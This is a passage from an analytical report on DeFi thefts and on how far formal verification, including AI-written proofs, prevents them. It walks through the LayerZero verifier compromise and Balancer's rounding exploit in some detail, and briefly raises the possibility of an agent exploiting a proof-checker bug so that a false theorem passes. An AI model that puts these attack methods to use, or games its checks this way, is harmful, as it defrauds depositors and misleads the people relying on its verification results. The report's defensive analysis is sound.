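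The KelpDAO theft used no such loan, but it shows how far damage can spread between connected services. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether deposited with the Ethereum network. To let people use rsETH on other networks, it locked tokens in a contract on Ethereum and issued the same number of copies elsewhere. The system was sound as long as the contract held at least as many tokens as there were copies. The company LayerZero ran the verifier that confirmed when someone had destroyed a copy and could reclaim the locked original.

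LayerZero (2026) says the attack began on 6 March, when the attackers tricked one of its developers and stole the credentials for an active session. They got into the company's cloud systems and tampered with two servers that reported the state of the blockchains. The servers kept giving correct answers to LayerZero's monitoring tools but gave false ones to the verifier. The attackers then flooded an outside data provider with traffic so that the verifier would rely only on the two tampered servers. At 17:35 UTC on 18 April, the verifier approved a message that nobody had legitimately sent, and the contract released 116,500 rsETH, leaving 223.

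KelpDAO had required approval from only one verifier. LayerZero stresses this, and has reason to, because its own servers had failed. LayerZero used to accept any arrangement a customer chose, but now refuses to act as the only verifier.

Selling so much rsETH would have driven down its price, so the thief took 89,567 of the tokens to Aave, a large lending service, and used them as collateral to borrow about $193 million in ether and a related token. Aave's code worked as designed, but it still valued the stolen rsETH at full price. By the time Aave began freezing its rsETH markets at about 19:00, some 85 minutes after the theft, the thief had already taken out the loans.

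Depositors who had lent their ether through Aave faced a loss and rushed to withdraw. Delphi Digital reports that within hours borrowers had taken all the available money in Aave's markets for ether and three large dollar-linked tokens. Some people who couldn't withdraw their ether borrowed dollar tokens against it, which spread the shortage to markets unrelated to rsETH. Two days after the theft, Aave had less than $20 of idle ether on each of five networks. This shortage also slowed Aave's normal defence against bad loans, in which outsiders repay a borrower's debt in exchange for the collateral.

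Nobody knew at first how large the loss was. Aave estimated $123.7 million if KelpDAO spread the shortfall over all rsETH holders, and $230.1 million if only holders on other networks bore it. *When the Peg Breaks* (Li and Xu, 2026) later put the loss at $195.3 million, close to the amount the thief had borrowed from Aave. Aave depositors who had supplied other assets bore all of it, while rsETH holders suffered no lasting loss. Other DeFi projects had pledged more than $300 million to a relief fund by the end of April.

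Li and Xu found the same thing in other failures. Many lenders assume that a token meant to hold a fixed value always does. Suppose such a token falls to 50 cents, but a lender still values it at a dollar and lends 90 cents against it. Anyone can buy the token for 50 cents, borrow 90 and never repay. In general, the gain per token is λq − p − k, where λ is the share of the value the lender will lend, q is the lender's price, p is the market price and k is the transaction cost. Depositors can lose up to 1 − p/(λq) of each dollar lent, or 44 cents in this example. Losses totaled $686.8 million across 15 events in three years in which lenders valued a fallen token above its market price. Lenders who had never held the token bore 66% of those losses.

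Ordinary programs are connected too, mostly through shared code and shared suppliers. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs used to record events. An attacker could take over a vulnerable program by getting it to record a specially written line of text. A US government review board reported the following year that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had predicted. Attackers could reach many machines, but they had to break into each victim separately and then find a way to make money. In Carlini and colleagues' formula for ordinary software, a shared library increases the number of victims, whereas composability in DeFi increases the amount a thief can take through a single victim.

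The XZ Utils case is closer to the attacks on Drift and LayerZero. XZ Utils is a compression library included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years helping its overworked maintainer, gained control over releases, and hid a back door in the code. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and found the back door before it reached most working systems. Planting it did not involve a flaw-finding agent, and scanning the rest of the library for mistakes would not have revealed it.

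The breach of LayerZero was an attack on a supplier, like the break-ins at software providers among Anthropic's 2026 cases. Hive Security (2026) reports from Verizon's data that third-party involvement in breaches rose 60% in a year. Martin expects more of these attacks and suggests two simple precautions, pinning each library to an exact version and waiting before giving developers a new release. A delay of a few weeks would have kept the XZ Utils back door out of a company's systems, just as a delay on administrators' orders would have given Drift time to react.

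The useful lesson from composability for owners of ordinary software is that a company can lose heavily because of a mistake by a supplier it relies on, as Aave's depositors did. Flash loans and the instant spread of losses between lenders have no close equivalent outside finance.

### Which software most resembles DeFi

The ranking below gives the most weight to payment, the biggest difference between contracts and other programs. Delay in fixing flaws comes second. Public source code counts for little because agents can now search closed code cheaply. Exchange wallets and payment systems therefore rank first even when their code is private, as the $6.3 billion theft from Binance suggests. Neglected business servers rank above open-source libraries because breaking into a server gives an attacker a specific victim to extort, while a library flaw is useful only through the programs that include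 it.

The ranking is a judgment about how well DeFi thefts predict attacks for profit, so a low rank does not mean low danger. Industrial equipment ranks last mainly because a thief would find it hard to make money from attacking it, but that would not deter a hostile state.

| Rank | Kind of software | Can attackers study it? | Do flaws stay open? | Does a break-in pay? | Can the damage spread? |
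|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange wallets and payment systems | Partly, or after breaking in | Usually not for long once the owner knows | At once, though others may freeze the money | To customers and connected services |
| 2 | Neglected business servers and remote-access devices | Yes, often by decompiling | Often for weeks or longer | Through ransom, or sale of access or data | Through the victim's network and to its customers |
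| 3 | Widely used open-source libraries | Yes, from the source | Often, in programs that still include an old version | Only through the programs that use them | To a great many victims, one at a time |
| 4 | Browsers, phones and desktop operating systems | Yes, from source or by decompiling | Usually briefly once a fix exists, but for years on unsupported systems | Through brokers, or after further steps | To many users, one at a time |
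| 5 | Industrial and medical devices | Yes, but attackers may need the equipment | Often for years | Rarely, except through extortion | Mostly through physical harm and lost services |

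## What formal verification has and has not prevented in DeFi

Goertzel and Buterin expect formal verification to protect software from automated attackers. DeFi companies have already tried it. In 2022 the security firm Certora proved several properties of contracts belonging to Balancer, a trading service. In November 2025 attackers took more than $120 million from Balancer and services that had copied its code, without violating any of the properties Certora had proved.

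### What a proof about a contract establishes

Suppose a contract works as a simple bank. When a customer deposits ether, the contract adds it to their recorded balance. When a customer withdraws, the contract sets their balance to zero and then pays out the previous balance. The developers want to be sure that no customer can withdraw more than they deposited, no matter what calls anyone makes or in what order.

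Nobody can test every sequence of calls, but a short argument covers them all. For any customer, let d be the total deposited, w the total withdrawn and b the recorded balance. The claim is that b = d − w at all times.

1. At launch, all three are zero, so the claim holds.
2. A deposit raises b and d by the same amount.
3. A withdrawal lowers b to zero and raises w by whatever b was.
4. Failed calls and other customers' calls change none of the three.

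The equation therefore holds after any number of calls. Since a balance can't be negative, w can't exceed d.

Step 3 depends on the order of events. Suppose Alice has deposited 10 ether and Bob's program 5, but the contract has the reentrancy flaw and pays before it sets the balance to zero. Bob's program can then withdraw its 5 ether three times and leave with all 15. An attempted proof of the property would fail at step 3, and a good tool would return Bob's sequence of calls as a counterexample.

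The developers could have chosen a weaker property by mistake, such as "total withdrawals never exceed total deposits". It sounds almost the same, but it is true even of the faulty contract, because Bob took exactly the 15 ether that the two customers had put in. The blockchain already guarantees this property, since a contract can't pay out ether it doesn't have, so a proof of it would be correct but useless.

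Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, points out that a contract that rejects every call satisfies any rule of this kind, including the stronger property, so customers also need a proof that their withdrawals will go through. The stronger property also doesn't restrict an administrator who can replace the code.

Developers can prove such properties in two main ways. The first uses a solver, a program that looks for values that break the property. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025) describes two tools that work this way, SolCMC and the Certora Prover, which translate the contract and the property into a logical formula for the solver. This is largely automatic, but the solver can fail on complicated arithmetic. The second uses a proof assistant such as Lean, where a person or an AI agent writes the proof and a small program checks every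 step. This takes more work but can handle harder properties.

### Balancer's missing property

Balancer runs pools of tokens that customers trade against. To compare tokens of different value, a pool multiplies each amount by an exchange rate. It calculates in whole units, each usually a billionth of a billionth of a token, and drops any fraction of a unit.

Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenZeppelin, describe a withdrawal from the attack in which the thief took 17 of a token's smallest units at an exchange rate of about 1.058. The pool should have charged for 17 × 1.058 = 17.99 units, but it dropped the fraction and charged for 17, a discount of 5.5%. On a trade of 17 whole tokens, the same rounding would lose less than one unit in 18 quintillion.

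A 5.5% discount on 17 units is worth nothing by itself, so the thief first had to make the pool tiny. Balancer let customers sell pool shares they didn't yet own if they settled the debt by the end of the transaction. The thief sold borrowed shares for nearly all the pool's tokens, then repeated the rounding trade many times, each time lowering the pool's calculated value and with it the price of a share. Finally, the thief bought back the shares they owed. With invented figures, someone might sell 1,000 borrowed shares for $1,000, push the price down by 90%, buy the shares back for $100 and keep $900.

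Balancer's developers knew that the function rounded in the wrong direction for some trades. They wrote in a code comment that they expected the effect to be minimal, and an early version of the comment added that there would be no error unless someone changed how the scaling factors worked. The developers changed how they worked in July 2021, when they added exchange rates.

Four security firms examined parts of Balancer's second version. The table covers three of them, based on accounts by Brener and colleagues, Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) and Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025).

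| Date | Firm | What it examined | Result for this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Early pools and the central vault | The flaw did not exist yet |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | Early version | Found similar rounding errors |
| August–September 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Changes to the stable pool and its arithmetic | Pools with exchange rates were outside the review |
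| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | Linear pools | Reported the rounding problem, with "undetermined severity" |
| 2022 | Certora | Stable pools | Proved properties that did not cover rounding |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | The type of pool later robbed | The arithmetic library was outside the review |

Trail of Bits had seen the problem four years before the theft but could not tell whether it was exploitable. Excluding the library in 2022 may not fully explain why the error was missed later, because Brener and colleagues trace the error to the pools' scaling code.

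Certora had proved that customers' shares never add up to more than the recorded total, and that nobody can create shares without adding assets to the pool. Both resemble the weak property of the toy bank. They concern totals, and the thief could profit without breaking either one. Certora now names two properties that would have exposed the flaw:

- Swapping one token for another and back again never leaves a customer with more than they started with.
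- No customer's action lowers the value of a pool share.

The rounding trade breaks both rules, but Certora might not have been able to prove or refute them on the real code in 2022. It had simplified some of the pool's arithmetic to make the proofs manageable, which it concedes can hide small rounding errors. Balancer's third version has a simpler design, but its vault was still too complex for a full proof, so Certora checked the round-trip rule on a simplified pool and added tests. Trail of Bits, which sells audits, considers fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs) the most effective technique for rules like these, with formal proof as a complement.

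An emergency pause limited Balancer's losses after formal proofs had failed to prevent the theft. According to ForkLog, Balancer's preliminary report found that an automatic system paused the newer v6 pools before thieves could take much. The period for pausing the v5 pools had expired, and they suffered most of the damage. Pauses this fast had been rare. Zhou and colleagues found that only 51 of 87 robbed protocols paused within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour.

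### Do proved protocols lose less?

Formal verification's successes are harder to document than its failures. In June 2025 Certora reported that its engineers had used formal verification to find and correct a "subtle but significant" flaw in how infiniFi, a DeFi service, pays customers who redeem their tokens. No one knows how much money the correction saved.

In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) had AI agents specify and verify real contracts. While specifying the Ethereum Attestation Service, a registry of signed statements, an agent ran into a compiler bug that random tests had missed. When the contract replaced a stored list, the loop that should have cleared the old data could stop immediately and leave it there. The specification took about four hours of agent time and 16 messages from people. This is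 a weak example of prevention because the bug was already known, needs an unusual storage position and was present in the live contract, but a team could do the same work before launch.

Human reviewers find serious flaws too. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) lists 21 problems from a six-week review, including three that could have let someone drain the vault. Any estimate of what proofs prevent should therefore use a good audit as the baseline, rather than no checking.

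The best comparison of loss rates covers audits, not formal verification. Zhou and colleagues matched thefts up to April 2022 against a list of 776 protocols. Thieves had robbed 23 of the 563 audited protocols (4.1%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.5%).

Newer data look much worse for audits, but they include only protocols that thieves robbed. Beyer found that services with at least one public audit suffered 105 of 218 thefts and about 55% of the losses. If audited services hold most of the money in DeFi, those figures could still reflect well on audits.

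Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026), in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, checked whether audits had covered the part that failed. Of 135 incidents in the first half of 2026, 68 hit projects with a known earlier audit. In 46 of those, the attackers got in through something no audit had covered, such as a signing key, a website script or code added later. Those 46 incidents accounted for 94.4% of the 68 projects' losses, or 72.1% excluding Drift and KelpDAO. Another 20 incidents involved something that auditors had examined, and together they cost $35 million. Two of the three researchers work for ack3, which sells reviews that extend beyond the agreed code, but they acknowledge that their data cannot measure how well audits work.

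None of these datasets separates proved protocols from those that were only audited, and a simple comparison would be misleading even if they did. Rich protocols can afford proofs, but they also attract more thieves. If each proved protocol faced ten times as many serious attempts as an unproved one, and proofs stopped 80% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, it would still suffer twice as many thefts. A comparison could also make proofs look more effective than they are, because teams that pay for them probably take more care with everything else. Similarly, the gap that Zhou and colleagues found may be due as much to careless teams skipping audits as to the audits themselves.

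A fair test would compare annual losses per dollar held across protocols of similar size and age. It would also have to record which properties each team had proved, because otherwise Balancer would count as fully protected.

### Four ways a theft gets past a proof

A thief can steal from a formally verified protocol by exploiting code that the proof does not cover. The proof may cover the exploited code but omit the property that the attack violates, as at Balancer. It may also rest on a false assumption about a price or another contract. Or the thief may compromise infrastructure, through keys, staff or suppliers.

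Beyer's breakdown of $7.76 billion in losses between January 2022 and March 2026 allows a rough estimate of each. The last column excludes centralized exchanges, on the assumption that all their losses came from stolen keys or deceived staff.

| What went wrong | All losses | Without centralized exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Keys, staff or suppliers | 55% | 36% |
| Code outside the proof | Up to 24% | Up to 34% |
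| Missing or wrong property | At least 8% | At least 12% |
| False assumption about a price, contract or vote | 12% | 17% |

The estimate required moving some losses between categories. Beyer describes the $624 million theft from Ronin, a network for games, as a theft of validators' keys. But the paper's total for attacks through people and keys in 2022 is only $502 million, so it must count Ronin in another category, almost certainly access control. The table lists Ronin in the first row instead, and moves the lending service Euler, which lost $197 million, from flash loans to flawed code.

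The weakest part of the table is the split between its two middle rows. Beyer's data show only that flawed code caused about 32% of losses, so the table divides that share using incidents from Gattermayer and colleagues. Excluding Drift and KelpDAO, about three quarters of the losses they could classify fell outside what the audits covered. Some of those losses involved keys instead of code, which is why the table uses "up to" and "at least". The calculation also assumes that a proof would cover the same code as an audit, but many proofs cover less.

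Even with perfect proofs of every contract, more than a third of DeFi's losses would still have occurred, and probably a larger share in early 2026, when infrastructure compromises dominated.

A proof may not cover the compiler. In July 2023 thieves took tens of millions of dollars from Curve, another trading service. Curve's source code specified one lock for all the functions that moved money, so that nobody could enter a second function while the first was running. The compiler instead created a separate lock for each function. A proof about the source would have wrongly confirmed that the lock worked, because the error was only in the bytecode. Baek later proved that bytecode from a corrected compiler enforces the lock, and reproduced the attack on code with the bug.

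Assumptions about other contracts are hard to remove because a contract has to rely on the data they return. Baek also proved that a share in a Uniswap V2 trading pool can lose value only through Uniswap's own fee, a property very close to the one Balancer lacked. The proof assumes that the pool's tokens report their balances reasonably, and nobody has proved that real tokens do.

The 12% for false assumptions may be too high, because price manipulation often results from a flaw in the contract itself. *Price is Only the Symptom* (2026) sorted 276 attacks by underlying cause and found that the causes included faulty internal accounting and badly synchronized pools as well as misplaced trust in prices. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) describes even the Balancer theft as price manipulation made possible by rounding.

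Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) argues that a formal model of the whole system would have listed the outside verifier as something KelpDAO trusted, and shown that one false approval could release the money. Runtime Verification sells such models. Writing down every trusted party would probably have exposed the danger, but a one-page list could have done the same, since anyone could read the setting that required only one verifier.

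### The price and pace of proofs

Proofs have become much easier to produce. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou's agents proved 35 real contracts, and the researchers measured the work in detail for nine of the hardest. These include the core of Morpho and Compound, two large lending services, and the contract that holds every pool in the latest version of Uniswap. These proofs took between six and 35 hours each, about 21 on average, and four needed no human help after the first instruction.

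The evaluation ran in one month on two subscriptions costing $200 each, or about $44 for each of the nine contracts. That probably understates the real cost, because the agents processed nearly 3.9 billion tokens, most of them repeated context. At assumed prices of $5 per million new input tokens, $0.50 per million repeated input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the proofs would cost about $330 per contract.

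A scan with A1 took 34 minutes on average and cost less than $7, so a proof takes roughly 40 times as long and costs between seven and 50 times as much. But a thief has to scan many contracts to find a flaw, while an owner has to prove only one contract correct. Xiao and colleagues' live scan with GPT-5 cost $1,738 for each flaw found, and by that measure a proof costs less than an attack.

These proofs show that the bytecode does what a readable specification describes, which would have ruled out a compiler error like Curve's. But a script drafts that specification by translating the source code. If the agents had done this for Balancer in 2022, the specification would have contained the same rounding error as the code, and the proof would still have succeeded. To rule out theft, someone still has to choose the right properties and prove them about the specification. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou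 demonstrated this on a simple token.

Baek's project went further, with proofs about eight pieces of deployed code. Agents wrote the proofs in 15 days under one person's direction, building on existing tools. One theorem concerns WETH9, a contract that holds about 2.16 million ether, worth around $3.7 billion in early December. It shows that an ordinary holder can withdraw under stated conditions, and it gives a formula for the exact number of fee units the withdrawal will use. All 3,748 real withdrawals that Baek could compare matched the formula. Another proof covers code that runs unchanged in 524,109 Uniswap pools.

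These results are not yet a guarantee for the live contracts. For WETH9 and the Uniswap pools, the theorems assume a condition on the contract's stored data that Baek has not checked on the real chain. Checking it is a finite job, but it requires listing everything in the contract's storage.

Whether a proof is worth buying now depends more on the cost of people's time than on the cost of computing. Suppose an expert spends a week choosing and checking the properties, at a cost of $8,000. Flawed code cost DeFi roughly 0.23% of the money it held per year, according to CertiK's early 2026 figures. If a proof prevented all such losses, it would pay for itself within a year on a contract holding about $3.6 million. If it prevented half of them, the contract would need to hold about $7.2 million. Minor tokens, which thieves can scan for about a dollar, hold far less than either amount.

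Verification has kept pace on price for large contracts, but not on coverage. The two projects together verified a few dozen contracts, while a single scan covered 2,849 tokens. OpenAI's safety filters also slowed the provers. The filters interrupted work on the attestation registry so often that the researchers abandoned the first session, and they split another proof into three parts.

### Specifications written by AI

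If expert time is the main cost, the obvious next step is to have agents write the properties as well. However, an agent might write a property that is true and provable but irrelevant, like the rule about total withdrawals.

*VerusEval* (2026) examines this problem for programs in Rust, a language used mostly for ordinary software. When a model writes both a function's stated requirements (its contract) and the proof, the checker confirms that the two agree, but "nothing checks the contract against the intended behavior". The framework therefore tests for contracts that almost any program would satisfy.

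Baek had the same difficulty. Agents wrote the theorem statements from informal instructions, and Baek read them, partly through the agents' explanations, but did not trace every definition in full. Some mistakes came to light, including a theorem that relied on an assumption that was false for the code it described. Baek concludes that the hard part was knowing that the statements meant what they should, not writing the proofs.

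An attacker can judge an exploit by its profit, but a defender has no equivalent test for whether a list of properties is complete. *Neuroforger* (2026) gives defenders some of the attacker's advantage by having language models construct concrete violations of a stated property, so that a tool can then certify them. This can show that a contract breaks a rule, but only if the developers thought of the rule.

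### Going back to old contracts

Most advice after the Balancer theft was to check code continually. Brener and colleagues want projects to retain a security firm permanently instead of buying separate reviews, which would also benefit security firms such as OpenZeppelin. Trail of Bits recommends updating a project's tests after every new kind of theft, because thieves reuse methods.

The case for this is strong now that thieves are returning to old code. In the 20 incidents where Gattermayer and colleagues found that auditors had examined the part that failed, the closest audit was a median of 18 months old, and eight were at least two years old. (Old audits may simply be common, so this does not show that risk rises with age.)

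Verifying unchanged code again achieves little unless new properties are added. In April 2025 Certora warned that tiny rounding mistakes had cost DeFi more than $100 million. Verifying Balancer's old pools again that month, with the round-trip rule added, might have found the flaw six months before the thief used it.

Proofs can now be updated quickly when code changes. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou updated their proof of the Safe wallet for four changes to its source code. Each repair took between 39 minutes and one hour 41 minutes, compared with 18 hours for the original proof. Changes to compiler settings could be much harder to handle, and one took 11 hours. A team could still run most repairs overnight, so code added after a review, like Balancer's exchange rates, would still be examined.

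The owner of an unchangeable contract can't repair it, but can warn customers or help move their money. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, report that Balancer and Certora took $4.1 million out of vulnerable older pools before thieves reached them. They did this only after learning from the attack what to look for.

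## Whether proof can keep pace for ordinary critical software

AI agents can now prove facts about an important contract for a few hundred dollars, but these contracts are small, since Ethereum limits each one to 24 kilobytes. The best-known proof about ordinary software also covers a small program. Researchers in Australia finished it in 2009 for seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system's core cut down to the few jobs that need full control of the machine. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the total cost was $4 million, or about $460 per line of code.

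Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change these economics. Language models suit writing proofs because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the agent then tries again. An early test supported this. Lean (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety check in the compiler for Move, a smart contract language. Sergey still had to supply the unusual ideas, but the work took 27 working days. Without AI, it would have taken an estimated five to six months, or four to five times as long.

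### 123 libraries in a few weeks

A much larger jump came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. All are in OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that runs fuzz tests on important open-source code. A fuzz test is a short program that passes generated data to a library to see if it crashes.

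Anthropic and Theorem turned each of these tests into a theorem. They compiled the test and its library into machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design. Each theorem is that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 tests and took a few weeks.

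An input of 64 megabytes has 512 million bits, so the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer that tries a million inputs a second tests about 32 trillion a year. The proofs cover every possible input, which explains how Claude could find bugs that had escaped years of fuzzing.

Claude patched those bugs before proving the affected programs safe, so the proofs hold only for the patched code. Users keep running the flawed version until maintainers accept the patch and users install it. Claude also failed on some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those without proofs.

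Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, estimates the project at a billion lines of Rocq. Assuming 12 tokens per line and $30 per million output tokens, a rough estimate for writing the proofs out once is $360,000, or about $2,900 per library. The actual cost could be several times higher because agents discard many attempts, or lower if scripts generated some of the text. Either way, it is a tiny fraction of seL4's cost.

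seL4's developers proved much more, though. They showed that the kernel does what a full description of its behavior requires, while the new theorems mostly rule out crashes. A decompression library that returned an empty file every time would satisfy them, unless the test itself checked the output. The theorems also leave out any function the tests don't call and any program with more than one thread (a sequence of steps that runs at the same time as others).

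Most people don't run these libraries on RISC-V either. They use x86 or ARM processors and the standard C library glibc, while the proofs used a simpler library, musl. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows that this makes proof much harder. Musl's text-comparison routine compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with four jumps, while the glibc version on Leip's test machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Zellic, a security firm, and its partner V12 started work in September and by the end of October had a proof about a complete run of an x86 program with glibc. The proof assumes one particular processor and a system that always gives the program the memory it requests, and it allows for a crash during start-up.

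Proofs for large programs are further off. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into the proof language Lean. A second agent checked each copy and its proofs. The resulting 613,318 lines of Lean cover 16% of CPython. At the same rate, the whole program would need about 3.8 million lines, which no longer seems out of reach. However, the proofs apply to the copies, which leave out memory bookkeeping and which Andrews and Zhang compared with the real program only by testing.

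The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) think finding bugs is what quick AI-driven proof attempts do best so far. Writing a proof forces the agent to consider unusual cases, so it finds bugs even if the finished theorem is of little use. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells more careful specifications.

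### One specification for thousands of programs

Claude could handle 123 libraries at once because they all needed nearly the same specification. The central part is memory safety, which requires every read and write to fall inside a block of memory that the program has reserved and not yet released. This requirement is the same for a video decoder as for a font reader. Google and Microsoft have each found that violations of memory safety accounted for about 70% of the serious flaws in their large C and C++ programs.

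Contracts have no equally useful shared property. Memory errors of this kind hardly arise in them, and the thefts come from mistakes about money, which differ from one service to the next. For example, the main theorem in Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* is that any transaction a new blockchain accepts can still pay its fees when it runs. The design requires accounts to keep a reserve for fees but lets some customers empty theirs, and the proof has to cover that exception exactly. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, with much weaker agents than today's, and most of it would be useless for a lending service.

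But contracts are easier to reason about once someone has written the specification. They run one transaction at a time, and the same transactions always give the same result. Ordinary programs often run several threads at once. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a third thread raises that to about 5.6 trillion. To avoid listing them all, a proof needs a rule that stays true through every one, and such a rule is hard to find. The processor can complicate this further by reordering reads and writes.

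The advantage of a shared specification is also limited to memory safety. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break the unwritten rules of how a program should work. These bugs seldom cause the failures that automated tools look for. The flaw in Log4j was a bug of this kind, as was the login bypass that Google attributed to criminals using AI. Log4j is written in Java, which prevents most memory errors, and attackers got in through the library's own lookup feature. To rule out such flaws, developers have to write down what their own program should do, as Balancer's developers should have done.

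Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal shows what this involves. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, had agents prove that Signal's machine code protects messages in several ways, including after an attacker has stolen some of the keys. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. (Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, say "over three million", so the two counts may cover different things.)

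Nobody has to read the proof, but someone has to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, three times the length of seL4's C code. Later projects can reuse the processor description but not the rules about Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover only a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

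### Correct code for a weak algorithm

DeFi thieves get around proofs by exploiting code the proof doesn't cover, a property it omits, or a false assumption it relies on, or by using stolen keys and compromised suppliers. Ordinary software has all these weaknesses, in different proportions.

Code outside the proof is a bigger problem for ordinary software than for smart contracts because ordinary programs are much larger. Leaving a property out of the specification is less of a problem for memory safety but just as serious for everything else. Specifications can also be wrong. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified parts of libcrux, a cryptographic library. Symbolic Software (2026), which was in a public quarrel with the library's developers, responded by reporting three bugs. Two were in the specification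 of ML-KEM, an encryption method meant to withstand quantum computers.

Unlike in DeFi, the false assumptions in ordinary critical software are rarely about prices, but they can do more damage. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there.

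A proof can establish that cryptographic code computes a function f correctly for every input. Security also requires that nobody without the key can undo f in a practical amount of time. For widely used encryption, the second requirement is an assumption, which people believe because experts have tried for years to break the algorithm and failed. If the assumption is false, the proof shows only that the code correctly computes a weak function, and a verified library is as exposed to attacks on that function as an unverified one.

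The owners have to replace the algorithm, because a better proof wouldn't fix this. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do so in their own systems by the first half of 2027. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM, but the new algorithms need new code and new proofs for that code. Developers can also combine two unrelated algorithms, as Signal's handshake does, so that an attacker has to break both.

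Keles wants people to state which properties a proof establishes and what it assumes, instead of calling software "formally verified." This matters more now that agents produce so many proofs. When seL4's developers called their kernel verified, other experts had examined the claim for years. An agent's theorem may have had no expert review, and the agent may even have found a bug that makes the proof checker accept a false theorem.

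### Cheaper defences

Proof has to compete with methods that cost less. The best results come from memory-safe languages such as Rust, whose compiler rejects most memory errors before the program runs. Google began writing much of Android's new code in these languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. By then Android had about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one possible memory vulnerability and fixed it before release. Google put the rate for C and C++ at about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines.

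For new code, that is hard for proof to beat. Google also found that Rust changes needed less review time. But programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks, and a Rust program usually stops when it tries to access memory it shouldn't, which can take a service offline. The proofs for the 123 libraries rule out that kind of stop as well. Rewriting old C code is also slow, and the new version can introduce logic bugs. According to the blog kirancodes, ten agents have written and proved a new version of zlib, a very common compression library, but programs have to switch to it before it protects anyone.

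Fuzzing is still the cheapest way to start. By 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic notes that fuzzers did help attackers, as people once feared, but are now a standard defence. Claude also took its theorems from fuzz tests, so a project that writes good fuzz tests has already done part of the specification.

Isolation limits the harm from flaws that nobody has found. Firefox, for example, runs some of the libraries that handle fonts and spelling in closed compartments, so a flaw in one doesn't give an attacker control of the whole browser. Isolation slows software somewhat and takes some engineering work, but it works against memory errors, logic bugs and malicious updates alike. In *ExploitGym*, the standard defences, which include such barriers, stopped most but not all of Mythos Preview's exploits. That is a reason to prove the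 barriers correct. They are fairly small, and every program behind them would benefit from the proof.

seL4 does this job. In a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, engineers used it to separate the software on an unmanned helicopter. Professional attackers, starting with full control of one compartment, could not reach the flight controls.

The remaining option is to find and fix flaws faster. In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for them. FuzzingBrain, which grew out of one of the finalists, later reported 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers had fixed 36 of these, or 58%, compared with 12% of Anthropic's reports by November. FuzzingBrain sent far fewer reports, so maintainers may have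 found them easier to deal with.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders should prove whole types of flaw impossible instead of racing to patch. Galois is paid to do this kind of work, but one part of its case is strong. A scan's results depend on the model that runs it, so a better model may find flaws the last one missed. A sound proof of memory safety holds however capable the attacker is, as long as the code and the assumptions stay the same.

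### A small library and a large application

Suppose a funder must choose between scanning and proof for each of two programs. One is a small library that many products include and rarely update. The other is a large application whose maker releases fixes every week. All the figures below are invented.

Attackers use each flaw secretly for eight weeks before the developers learn of it, and can then keep using it until users install the fix. Each week of use costs the victims $10,000.

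| | Small library | Large application |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share of code changed each year | 5% | 30% |
| Flaws attackers find each year | 2 | 40 |
| Weeks until users install a fix | 30 | 1 |
| Losses over five years | $3.8 million | $18 million |

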